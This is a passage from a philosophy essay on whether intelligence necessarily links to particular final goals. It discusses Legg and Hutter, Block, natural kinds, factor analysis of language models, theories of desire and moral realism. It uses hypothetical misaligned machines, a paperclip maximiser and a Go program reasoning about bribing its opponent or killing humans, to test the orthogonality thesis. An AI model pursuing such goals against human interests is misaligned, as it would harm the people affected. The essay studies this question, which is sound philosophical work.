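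- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its expected reward across all these environments, with simple ones counting for more. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

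Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a 3-bit description and a weight of 1/8, and a board game with a 10-bit description and a weight of 1/1,024. A generalist that earns 0.8 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the board game scores about 0.1. A specialist that earns 0 in the guessing game and a perfect 1 in the board game scores about 0.001. This is why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence, lower than a simple program that only keeps statistics on which actions have paid off. AIXI has the highest possible score.

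No computer can calculate Υ exactly, and which of two agents scores higher can depend on the programming language used to measure the environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. These objections concern how to weight the environments. With different weights, the formula would still measure what agents achieve, not how they work.

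Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, depends only on π, the rule that specifies what the agent does in each circumstance. No discovery about mechanisms could therefore add a necessary condition to intelligence in this sense. Suppose neuroscientists discover that human planning relies on some mechanism M. A system without M that followed the same rule π would have the same Υ, so M isn't necessary for that degree of intelligence. Legg and Hutter welcome this consequence. They treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, which might include capacities that humans lack.

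Someone might still find that nothing without M could follow such a rule. This would not be a necessity of Kripke's kind if it followed from the mathematics of the rule or from physics. In the first case it would be a priori, and in the second it would be nomological, like the thermodynamic law that every heat engine gives off waste heat, whatever its design.

Taken literally, Legg and Hutter's formula links intelligence to a goal, because an agent scores highly only by collecting reward. A brilliant planner that gives up reward whenever collecting it would mean fewer paperclips scores lower than AIXI. But this link is a priori, since it follows from the formula alone, and it is easy to remove. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. If that system rewarded paperclips,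 a paperclip maximiser could score as well as any other agent.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour. He criticises the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine counts as intelligent if judges who converse with it by text can't tell it from a person. Block regards the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence.

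Block imagines that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. Each time the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all the lines so far and prints the next line. This machine would pass the test, but it only looks up replies, and Block concludes that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

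Nobody could build the machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the table would need replies for 10^90 exchanges, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is asking what intelligence is. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible circumstance while only one was intelligent.

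Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high Υ, their measure of intelligence, can solve a huge range of problems, and they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This reply requires some difference between what the machine says and what an intelligent person would say. One difference is that the machine has nothing to say after the hour is up, but Block could make the stored conversations longer.

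Block's verdict that the lookup-table machine isn't intelligent is hard to reject, but it can be explained in two ways. Suppose scientists discovered that human brains are lookup tables too. We might conclude that intelligence has been a matter of looking things up all along. In that case "intelligence" works like "water", which names a hidden nature, and Block's machine isn't intelligent only because it differs from us inside. Or we might conclude that nobody has ever been intelligent, because we can know by reflection that looking things up never counts as intelligence.

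Only the first conclusion would support a hidden nature. Block's method fits the second better, because he reached his verdict without doing any neuroscience, though a defender of the first can reply that he assumed brains don't work like lookup tables. Either way, his example rules out only lookup tables, and a claim linking intelligence to goals would have to pick out one of the countless other mechanisms, or a narrow group of them.

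### Kinds as clusters

Some natural kinds have no simple essence like the chemical composition of water. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, but a tiger can lack any of these. The philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. In a species, the mechanisms are common descent and interbreeding.

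Intelligence could plausibly be a kind of this sort. In a statement that Legg and Hutter quote, 52 experts describe it as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. If a single mechanism explains why these abilities go together in people, "intelligence" might refer to the abilities together with that mechanism, and we could identify the mechanism only through empirical research.

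Boyd's account doesn't help much with a claim linking intelligence to final goals. Concern for others might belong to the cluster, and a superintelligence might still lack it, just as a tiger may lack stripes. To show that the link is necessary, a defender would have to say that the mechanism holding the cluster together is essential to intelligence and can't operate without the goal, and Boyd's account doesn't support either claim.

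### The general factor

Psychologists have looked for something behind the cluster for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers estimate *g* with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that would account for the correlations among many scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human scores, and estimates of *g* from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

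Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain why the scores correlate. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the summary could exist without the capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, one factor accounts for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is within the range found in humans, even though there is no general ability.

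Davide Serpico, in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), argues that general intelligence as psychometricians conceive of it doesn't correspond to a real division in the mind. He considers Boyd's account as an alternative but doubts that too, and concludes that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind.

Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of problems, as a mental test. Krakauer uses benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a wider selection of common benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity.

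| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after removing the tendency of later models to score higher |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains of creativity | 81.5% |

Some analyses find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), a single factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, but up to three factors are stronger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 language models that found several correlated factors, including comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that the general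 factor explains nearly all the differences between models on two benchmarks that mix many tasks, but much less on narrower tests, such as mathematics and following instructions.

Krakauer finds that the factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among those from the following six months. He suggests that AI companies had begun to specialise. Each group had only seven models, so this is weak evidence, and Krakauer calls results from such small samples provisional.

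He also reports that the scores have an average correlation of −0.24 after he subtracts the general factor, but this is not evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. Five such remainders will have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

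Even a very strong factor wouldn't show that AI systems share an underlying nature. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and their makers aim at the same benchmarks, so their scores could rise together without any common capacity. Factor analysis also explains differences between systems, so it would miss a nature they all shared. Every sample of water contains hydrogen in the same proportion, for example, so hydrogen could never show up as a factor in a comparison of water samples. Researchers would have to look inside the systems to find a shared mechanism.

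### If intelligence is like jade

Suppose researchers found that one mechanism underlies intelligence in people and a different one underlies it in language models. Something similar happened with jade. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists discovered that what people called jade was two minerals, jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium and magnesium, but people went on using the word for both. Putnam mentions jade as a case where two quite different microstructures produce the same surface qualities.

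Philosophers call a property *multiply realised* when different underlying states can play the same role. Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain is like this, since an octopus presumably feels pain although its brain is very different from ours. Intelligence seems at least as likely to be multiply realised. Crows solve problems without the six-layered cortex that mammals have, and language models have no biological neurons.

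If "intelligence" works like "jade", the necessary truth we discover might be that anything intelligent runs on M or N. That truth would link intelligence to a goal only if both mechanisms involved that goal, and we could learn little about one mechanism from evidence about the other. Jaegwon Kim pointed out in 1992 that if every piece of jade we had tested turned out to be jadeite, our results would not support conclusions about nephrite. Likewise, a proof that the human mechanism guarantees concern for others would not support any conclusion about a machine that ran on a different mechanism.

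The ordinary word "intelligence" seems mostly to name a role, perhaps with a restriction that excludes lookup tables. We readily call octopuses clever without knowing how their brains work, and it is hard to believe that we would stop after dissecting one. People could still decide that only the human mechanism counts, as jewellers might have decided that nephrite was never real jade.

Someone who believes intelligence has a hidden nature can best defend that view by describing the mechanism as an algorithm. Two chess programs can make the same moves using different algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on neurons or silicon. So an algorithm can be hidden from observers and still be shared by brains and machines. Block's psychologism is about processing at this level. If people, crows and language models all turned out to plan with the same algorithm, intelligence might have a hidden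 nature.

But the more varied these systems are, the more abstract the description of their common algorithm must be. "It predicts the results of its actions and chooses the best" fits nearly all of them, but only because it repeats Bostrom's definition, whose implications we can work out by reflection. To establish an a posteriori link, researchers would need to find an algorithm specific enough to be a discovery but general enough to be present in everything we call intelligent, and nobody has found one so far.

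### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the debate about dangerous machines needs a wider notion of intelligence than Bostrom's. They reconstruct the usual argument as resting on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first premise is true only of *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, while the second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. The argument would then use "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion would not follow.

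They believe that a machine needs general intelligence to be an existential threat because it would have to think beyond its assigned task. A chess program, however strong, has no information about the world outside the board. To endanger anyone, it would have to realise that its success depends on things like its power supply. People often think beyond the task in this way. An adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

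Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent Go program that can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say that a line between these two thoughts would seem arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental. He calls a thought *weakly* accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can, but would be less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström says that, for a machine that cares only about winning at Go, it is also false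 that killing all humans has negative utility.

That is true only if "utility" means utility by the machine's own standard, and Müller and Cannon presumably mean something more objective. Häggström has a better answer. If "negative utility" means more suffering and less pleasure overall, the machine could agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still do it, because it doesn't care about suffering.

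This also explains why the line isn't arbitrary. Wanting to win gives a machine a reason to ask whether bribery would help, but not to ask whether winning is worthwhile. If it did ask, it would need a standard for answering. Like Dung, Häggström thinks that a paperclip maximiser would judge a change of goal by its effect on the number of paperclips, and so would usually keep the goal it has.

In some cases, though, an agent can reflect on its final goal, and even replace it, using only instrumental intelligence. Häggström describes a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy paperclips unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to make 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent could have a stable final goal such as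 making paperclips. His opponents may deny this if they think that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be motivated by them.

### Whether the wider notion gives a link by definition

The ability to revise one's goals, which Müller and Cannon include in general intelligence, doesn't link intelligence to any particular goal, since an agent can have the ability and not use it. We could add to the definition that a generally intelligent agent must actually give up goals that aren't worth pursuing. Then, if making paperclips isn't worthwhile in itself, no generally intelligent agent would have it as its only final goal. But this would be true by definition, and so a priori, rather than a discovery about machines. The paperclip maximiser in world 2 would not be "generally intelligent" in this sense.

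The link between intelligence and final goals could be an empirical matter if "general intelligence" refers to whatever process lets humans think beyond the task in front of them. Perhaps we use the same process to realise that a chess computer needs electricity and that a child's happiness matters more than winning. If that process were the nature of general intelligence, and nothing could have it without being able to question its own goals, the link would be an a posteriori necessity of the kind Kripke described. Müller and Cannon don't claim this, though it would explain why they find the line between the Go program's thoughts arbitrary.

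Even this would only show that every generally intelligent agent *can* question its goals. To rule out the paperclip maximiser, someone would also have to show that an agent that questions the goal of making paperclips necessarily abandons it or adopts another final goal alongside it. If a machine could think far beyond its task without ever questioning its goal, a different process would be able to perform many of the same functions. We would then have to decide, as people did with jade, whether to use one word for both.

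## Whether "final goal" names a hidden nature

Either term in a claim linking intelligence to final goals could refer to something with a hidden nature. Even if "intelligence" names a role, "final goal" might work like "water" and refer to something whose nature only research on brains or machines could uncover. Bostrom does not define "final goal". The closest notion that philosophers have theories about is an *intrinsic desire*, a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. On one of these theories, desire has a hidden nature.

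### Desire and the brain's reward system

Timothy Schroeder defends that theory in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. A father who wants his daughter to be happy tends to do things that cheer her up, and he feels pleased when she laughs. Schroeder thinks these tendencies only help us to recognise a desire, as clarity and wetness help us to recognise water. On his view, the father's state is a desire because of its role in what psychologists call reward-based learning. When the father sees that his daughter is happy, a signal in his brain strengthens the habits that led up to it, whether or not he notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the general form of the theory, that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

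Schroeder reaches this conclusion by looking for one underlying thing that explains all the familiar signs of desire. In the human brain, representations of the outside world and of the body's condition send signals to dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain. The dopamine drives learning, helps select actions, focuses thought and normally causes pleasure. So this reward system seems to be the common cause of most of what we associate with desire, and Schroeder argues that its direct effect is learning.

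Carolyn Morillo agrees about the common cause but thinks that the release of dopamine *is* pleasure, and therefore that desires are episodes of pleasure. In her favour, the reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure. But some drugs cause pleasure without acting on it, and rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. These findings fit Schroeder's view that dopamine is just one normal cause of pleasure.

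He also has reasons that don't depend on facts about the brain. Intentions and habits also move people to act, so a tendency to act can't be what distinguishes desire. People seem to want things that no action of theirs could bring about, such as for a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. He thinks that in mild depression, pleasure fades more than desire does.

The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts the outline of the dopamine system but finds Schroeder's bolder claims premature. For example, 14 per cent of the midbrain's dopamine cells fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, and dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty. The reviewer also suspects that Schroeder equivocates on "reward". Schroeder reasons that learning theory reveals the nature of reward, that a reward is something one desires, and that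 learning theory therefore reveals the nature of desire. But in ordinary speech a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever reinforces behaviour.

The theory can overturn ordinary judgements about what someone ultimately wants. Schroeder holds that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to things the child intrinsically desires, such as a steady blood sugar level, which the hypothalamus monitors. The reviewer calls this a stretch. But if Schroeder is right, a defender of a linking claim could suggest that we are similarly wrong about what an imagined paperclip maximiser ultimately wants. She would still have to explain why no possible machine could have a reward system that responds to representations of paperclips.

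### Creatures that want without learning

In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, tests Schroeder's theory with two cases modelled on Twin Earth. He grants that the reward system explains both motivation and pleasure in humans.

The Unconditionable are born fully formed, with all the abilities that humans need a reward system to learn, and reward can't change their dispositions. They have a state that moves them to do whatever they believe will bring about some outcome, and they feel happy if they succeed and frustrated if they fail. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, but reward strengthens only their unintentional tics. If a tic happens to come before something they represent as a reward, they tic more. They never do anything because they believe it will get them that reward.

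Sinhababu judges that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit don't, so reward-based learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. He concludes that desire "wears its essence on its sleeve". A commenter on his post replies that desire might still be a natural kind, in the sense that psychological laws apply to it, even if its essence isn't hidden. That may be right, but an a posteriori link requires a hidden essence.

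Schroeder could answer that our judgements are unreliable before we know the relevant science, since people in 1750 would have called XYZ water too. But most of us stop calling XYZ water when we learn its chemistry. It is much harder to believe that we would stop saying the Unconditionable want things once we learned how their brains work.

### Goals as dispositions and as interpretations

The most widely held theory identifies desire by what it does. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes such an account, on which a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. In the usual version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The belief condition excludes tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but not because she believes that some action will make her stutter.

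Dennis Stampe found a case that this version still gets wrong. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though she doesn't want to double-fault. One repair is to define a desire as a state whose *function* is to bring something about, since beliefs about double faults don't have the function of causing them. Warren Quinn imagined a harder case, a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in having them on. Many philosophers deny that this man wants the radios on, and someone could likewise deny that a paperclip-making machine wants paperclips.

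Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have certain beliefs and desires is for one's behaviour as a whole to make sense as rational in light of them. Dennett says that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". David Lewis held a related view, functionalism, on which a desire is any internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles.

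On all these accounts "desire" is a role term, without the hidden nature that Schroeder looks for.

### How much charity excludes

Interpreters need principles for choosing between explanations of the same behaviour, and philosophers call some of these "principles of charity". One principle is to interpret a creature as taking suitable means to its ends. Others concern what the creature wants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists platitudes that could serve as these, such as that creatures tend to desire what is good and what they need to survive. If such principles are part of what it is to have a goal, we might be able to rule out some bizarre goals by reflection alone.

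Requiring that an agent's means suit its ends rules out few goals. Suppose a machine has been making paperclips for ten years. It may want paperclips, or it may want paperclips until 2040 and staples after that. Both goals fit everything it has done, and a sensible interpreter attributes the simpler one. But if the machine is building staple factories that will open in 2040, the second goal explains its behaviour better. Interpreters use this kind of charity to choose between goals that fit the behaviour equally well, and it rarely rules out a goal that would change what the agent does.

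A principle that creatures desire what is good could exclude more goals. An interpreter who followed it might say that the machine really wants something sensible, such as human welfare, and mistakenly believes that paperclips promote it. But charity also requires us to avoid attributing foolish beliefs. These two requirements conflict in this case, which none of these philosophers discusses, and the machine's intelligence affects how we should weigh them. We can attribute a dull machine's behaviour to error, but we can't easily do so with a machine that predicts better than any human and goes on making paperclips after seeing that they help nobody. The more intelligent the agent, the more we have to explain its strange behaviour by strange goals. So charity seems to exclude *fewer* goals at high levels of intelligence, which is the reverse of what a linking claim needs.

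The platitudes also hold only typically, and a creature doesn't have to satisfy all of them to count as having desires, just enough of them. A paperclip maximiser would satisfy several. It would act on its beliefs about how to make paperclips, its attention would turn to news about them, and it would seek what it needed to survive, if only as a means. Someone could insist that nothing has a final goal unless some of its final goals are worthwhile. The maximiser would then have none, but only because of how "final goal" had been defined.

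### Applying the accounts to machines

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies dispositionalism and interpretationism to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act and keep a record of what happens to them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave one such agent a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then behaved in complex ways that would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. On either account, this behavior is good evidence that the agent had a goal, but not that the goal was *final*. The agent might treat the party only as a way of living up to its description. To find out, one would have to see what it did when pursuing the party no longer fit that description.

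Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism about language models doesn't require any particular internal states. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of the view and insist that the resulting desires are real. They compare beliefs and desires to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them. Goldstein also suggests that each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own desires. If so, "this system's only final goal is paperclips" could be true of one conversation and false of another with the same model.

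Philosophers disagree about whether to examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for finding desires among those states are too fragile, and would start from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, an approach that suits functionalism better.

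According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, whether a system has goals depends on how it came to behave as it does. He contrasts supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system receives an input, produces an output and then receives the correct output. The image classifier AlexNet learned to label photographs this way. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its outputs affect what it encounters next, so it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward later.

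The method that Butlin describes in most detail is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a machine gets reward only for paperclips, and it buys some wire. Buying wire brings no reward, so R is 0. But the machine can now make paperclips, an action it estimates at 10. If γ is 0.9 and its estimate for buying wire was 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so it raises that estimate. In this way, the reward for paperclips raises the estimates for the steps that lead to them.

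Butlin argues that a system has goals only if its behavior has been shaped by learning that responds to how its outputs contribute to later reward. AlexNet's function is to classify images, much as a heart's is to pump blood, but neither has a goal. Language models that have learned only to predict the next word don't have goals either, because their outputs during training had no effect on their later inputs. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

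Two cases show how these accounts differ. In one, engineers record everything a reinforcement learner would do and use supervised learning to train a copy that behaves the same way. In the other, they switch off a system's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin discusses both, and the table extends the comparison to the other accounts.

| Account | What would make "this system's only final goal is paperclips" true | Does the copy have the goal? | Does the system keep the goal when it can no longer learn? |
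|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder's | Representations of paperclips, and of nothing else, can drive its reward-based learning on their own | No, unless it also learns from reward | No |
| Dispositional | It would do whatever it believed would produce paperclips, even if it believed they would lead to nothing further, and it has no such disposition towards anything else | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretationist | The best explanation of its behaviour as a whole treats paperclips as its one ultimate aim | Yes | Yes |
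| Butlin's | Learning that responds to later reward has shaped its actions, and only paperclips brought reward | No | Yes |

A functional duplicate of a paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous whether or not we said it had the final goal of making paperclips. The same is true of a functional duplicate of an intelligent agent, whether or not we called it intelligent.

Butlin's account also leaves open what the system's goal is. He explains a reinforcement learner's behavior by how it contributes to greater reward, so the system's goal may be reward rather than paperclips, as with AIXI. On Schroeder's theory, the goal is whatever the system represents when the reward signal fires. If the system represents the reading on a paperclip counter, it wants a high reading. If a human operator or a game supplies the reward from outside, it is unclear whether the system's own representations drive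 its learning, and so whether it wants anything.

### If learning and desire are both reward processing

The strongest case for an a posteriori link would put a hidden nature at both ends. Nobody in this literature proposes it as an argument against the orthogonality thesis, but it would go like this:

1. Researchers find that all the sampled cases of intelligence depend on a single process, reward-based learning driven by the system's own representations.
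2. They also find that Schroeder is right about the sampled cases of desire, which consist in representations driving that same process.
3. "Intelligence" and "desire" are both natural kind terms, and the process is essential to each. So, necessarily, whatever is intelligent learns in this way, and whatever learns in this way has desires.
4. Therefore, necessarily, whatever is intelligent has desires.

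Anyone who sides with the Unconditionable, or who thinks that "intelligence" names a role, will reject the third step. But if the argument succeeds, it would establish the surprising a posteriori necessity that no superintelligence could predict and plan brilliantly while wanting nothing.

It wouldn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about *which* final goals an intelligent agent could have. The argument supports

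□∀x (if x has intelligence above *n*, then there is something that x desires)

while a requirement of the sort that would contradict the thesis is

□∀x (if x has intelligence above *n*, then there is something of kind K that x desires).

Even if every intelligent agent must have some final goal, it doesn't follow that they must all have a particular one. Similarly, every photograph must be of something, but that doesn't mean every photograph must be of a mountain. In Q-learning, for example, the reward R enters the update rule as a number, and the rule works the same way whether that number comes from paperclips, stamps or human happiness.

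One way to argue that intelligence restricts the content of goals is to look for goals that reward can't express. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. If the hypothesis is false, some goals don't fit any reward signal, and if intelligence also had to work by maximising reward, no intelligent agent could have those goals. That would be an exclusion of Kripke's kind, because it would combine a discovery about the nature of intelligence with mathematics about what that nature allows. But maximising paperclips is easy to express as a reward for each paperclip, so this argument wouldn't rule out a paperclip maximiser.

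A more promising premise is that reward-based learning can't produce high intelligence unless novelty or knowledge is itself rewarding. The finding that dopamine signals novelty gives this a little support, at least for animals. If this were true of every possible reward learner, every intelligent agent would value novelty or knowledge for its own sake, and none could have paperclips as its *only* final goal. But a reinforcement learner can explore by choosing actions at random, as many do at the start of training, so it can encounter new situations without finding them rewarding. And a machine with both knowledge and paperclips as final goals would hardly be safer than one with paperclips alone.

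To link intelligence to *good* goals, a defender could replace Schroeder's theory with one that builds value into desire. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good, in roughly the way that a face can look like Mikhail Gorbachev's. This would explain why Quinn's man doesn't seem to want the radios on, but it has trouble with rats, which want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. If the theory is true, paperclips appear good to a paperclip maximiser, so the defender also needs the premise that nothing worthless could appear good to a sufficiently intelligent agent. Stampe's view makes that premise hard to defend, because he distinguishes how good something seems from how good one believes it is. Paperclips might still seem good to a machine that knew they were worthless, just as two lines in an optical illusion can still look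 unequal to someone who has measured them.

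## Whether moral knowledge could necessarily motivate

A defender of a link between intelligence and good goals can argue from what a superintelligence would know rather than from the nature of desire. If there are truths about right and wrong, a superintelligence would presumably discover them, and perhaps nobody can fully grasp such a truth without being motivated by it. Philosophers have discussed this argument more than any other for the link. People outside philosophy may take something like it for granted, since Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, detect an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will also be more moral.

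### Three steps, each of which has to be necessary

The argument goes as follows:

1. Necessarily, any agent with intelligence above level *n* knows the moral truths.
2. Necessarily, any agent that knows the moral truths is motivated to act on them.
3. Necessarily, any agent with that motivation has a moral final goal.
4. So, necessarily, any agent with intelligence above *n* has a moral final goal.

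If we delete "necessarily" from any of the first three lines, the fourth no longer follows. Suppose that moral knowledge motivates people only because our ancestors evolved in groups and came to care about one another. Then the argument holds for creatures with a history like ours, but a machine might know all about morality without caring. A necessary link might still exist for some other reason, but this argument would not establish it. The argument also requires moral truths in every possible world that contains such an agent, since nobody can know truths that don't exist.

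For the link to be of Kripke's kind, at least one of the three steps must be a posteriori, because if reflection alone could establish all of them, it could also establish the conclusion.

Dung discusses a version by Häggström, who combines moral realism (there are objective moral truths), the view that we can know these truths, and motivational internalism (sincere moral judgements motivate). Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

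Human history gives some support to the idea that intelligence and morality go together. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But there were exceptions, and Dung considers Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking. If morality were necessarily linked to that level of intelligence, there would have been no exceptions.

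Another difficulty for the first step is that moral reasoning has to start from some moral opinions. False moral views can be consistent, so if an agent's first opinions are bad enough, better reasoning might make them more coherent without bringing them any closer to the truth.

### Goodness as a natural property

Some realists can answer this, because they think we learn about goodness by observation, much as we learn about water. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that goodness could not be a natural property such as pleasure. However pleasant something is, he said, it remains an open question whether it is good. But it was also an open question whether water was H2O before chemists analysed it. After Kripke and Putnam's work, realists could reply that Moore had shown only that no identity between goodness and a natural property is true by definition.

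Richard Boyd, who proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties, defended a view of this sort in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thinks a word refers to the property that causally regulates its use, so that what people say with the word tends to become approximately true of that property over time. On his account, "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, autonomy and artistic expression. These tend to support one another, and social arrangements such as democracy help hold them together. We can learn exactly what belongs to the cluster only from experience.

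David Brink defends a similar view in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He prefers to say that natural facts *constitute* moral facts, as particles constitute a table, because he thinks that different natural facts could have constituted the same moral ones.

If Boyd is right, the identity of goodness with this cluster is an a posteriori necessity, and the first step of the argument looks easier to defend. A superintelligence could study what makes people flourish as it studies anything else, whatever moral opinions it began with.

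In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a variant of Putnam's thought experiment. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates our use of "right" is, roughly, that of producing the best consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth also use a word "right" to assess actions. They argue about what is right and usually try to do it. But they are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are, and the property that regulates their use of the word has to do with strict duties.

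Suppose breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it, and an Earthling says that breaking it is right while a Twin says that it isn't. On Boyd's account, they are talking about different properties, so they may both be correct and don't disagree, just as Oscar and his double don't disagree when one calls H2O "water" and the other calls XYZ "water". Yet the Earthling and the Twin do seem to disagree about morality. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't refer in the way that "water" does.

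Realists have several replies. David Merli (2002) suggests that the two communities might agree if they carried their moral inquiries far enough, in which case their words could refer to the same property. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Two sports fans who agree on every fact about the racehorse Secretariat may still argue about whether he was an athlete, because they are disputing how to use the word "athlete". The Earthling and the Twin might similarly be disputing what to call "right", which matters a great deal if people do what they call right. Janice Dowell (2016) doubts that we should give much weight to our intuitions about the case, since competence in English gives us no authority about what words mean in an imaginary language. Putnam's argument is less vulnerable to this doubt, because he asks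 whether *our* word "water" applies to the liquid on Twin Earth.

These replies may well save Boyd's account of what moral words refer to, but they don't establish the second step of the argument, that moral knowledge necessarily motivates the person who has it. Knowing that a glass contains H2O doesn't make anyone thirsty. Similarly, someone might know that an action would promote friendship, autonomy and the rest of the cluster without wanting to do it.

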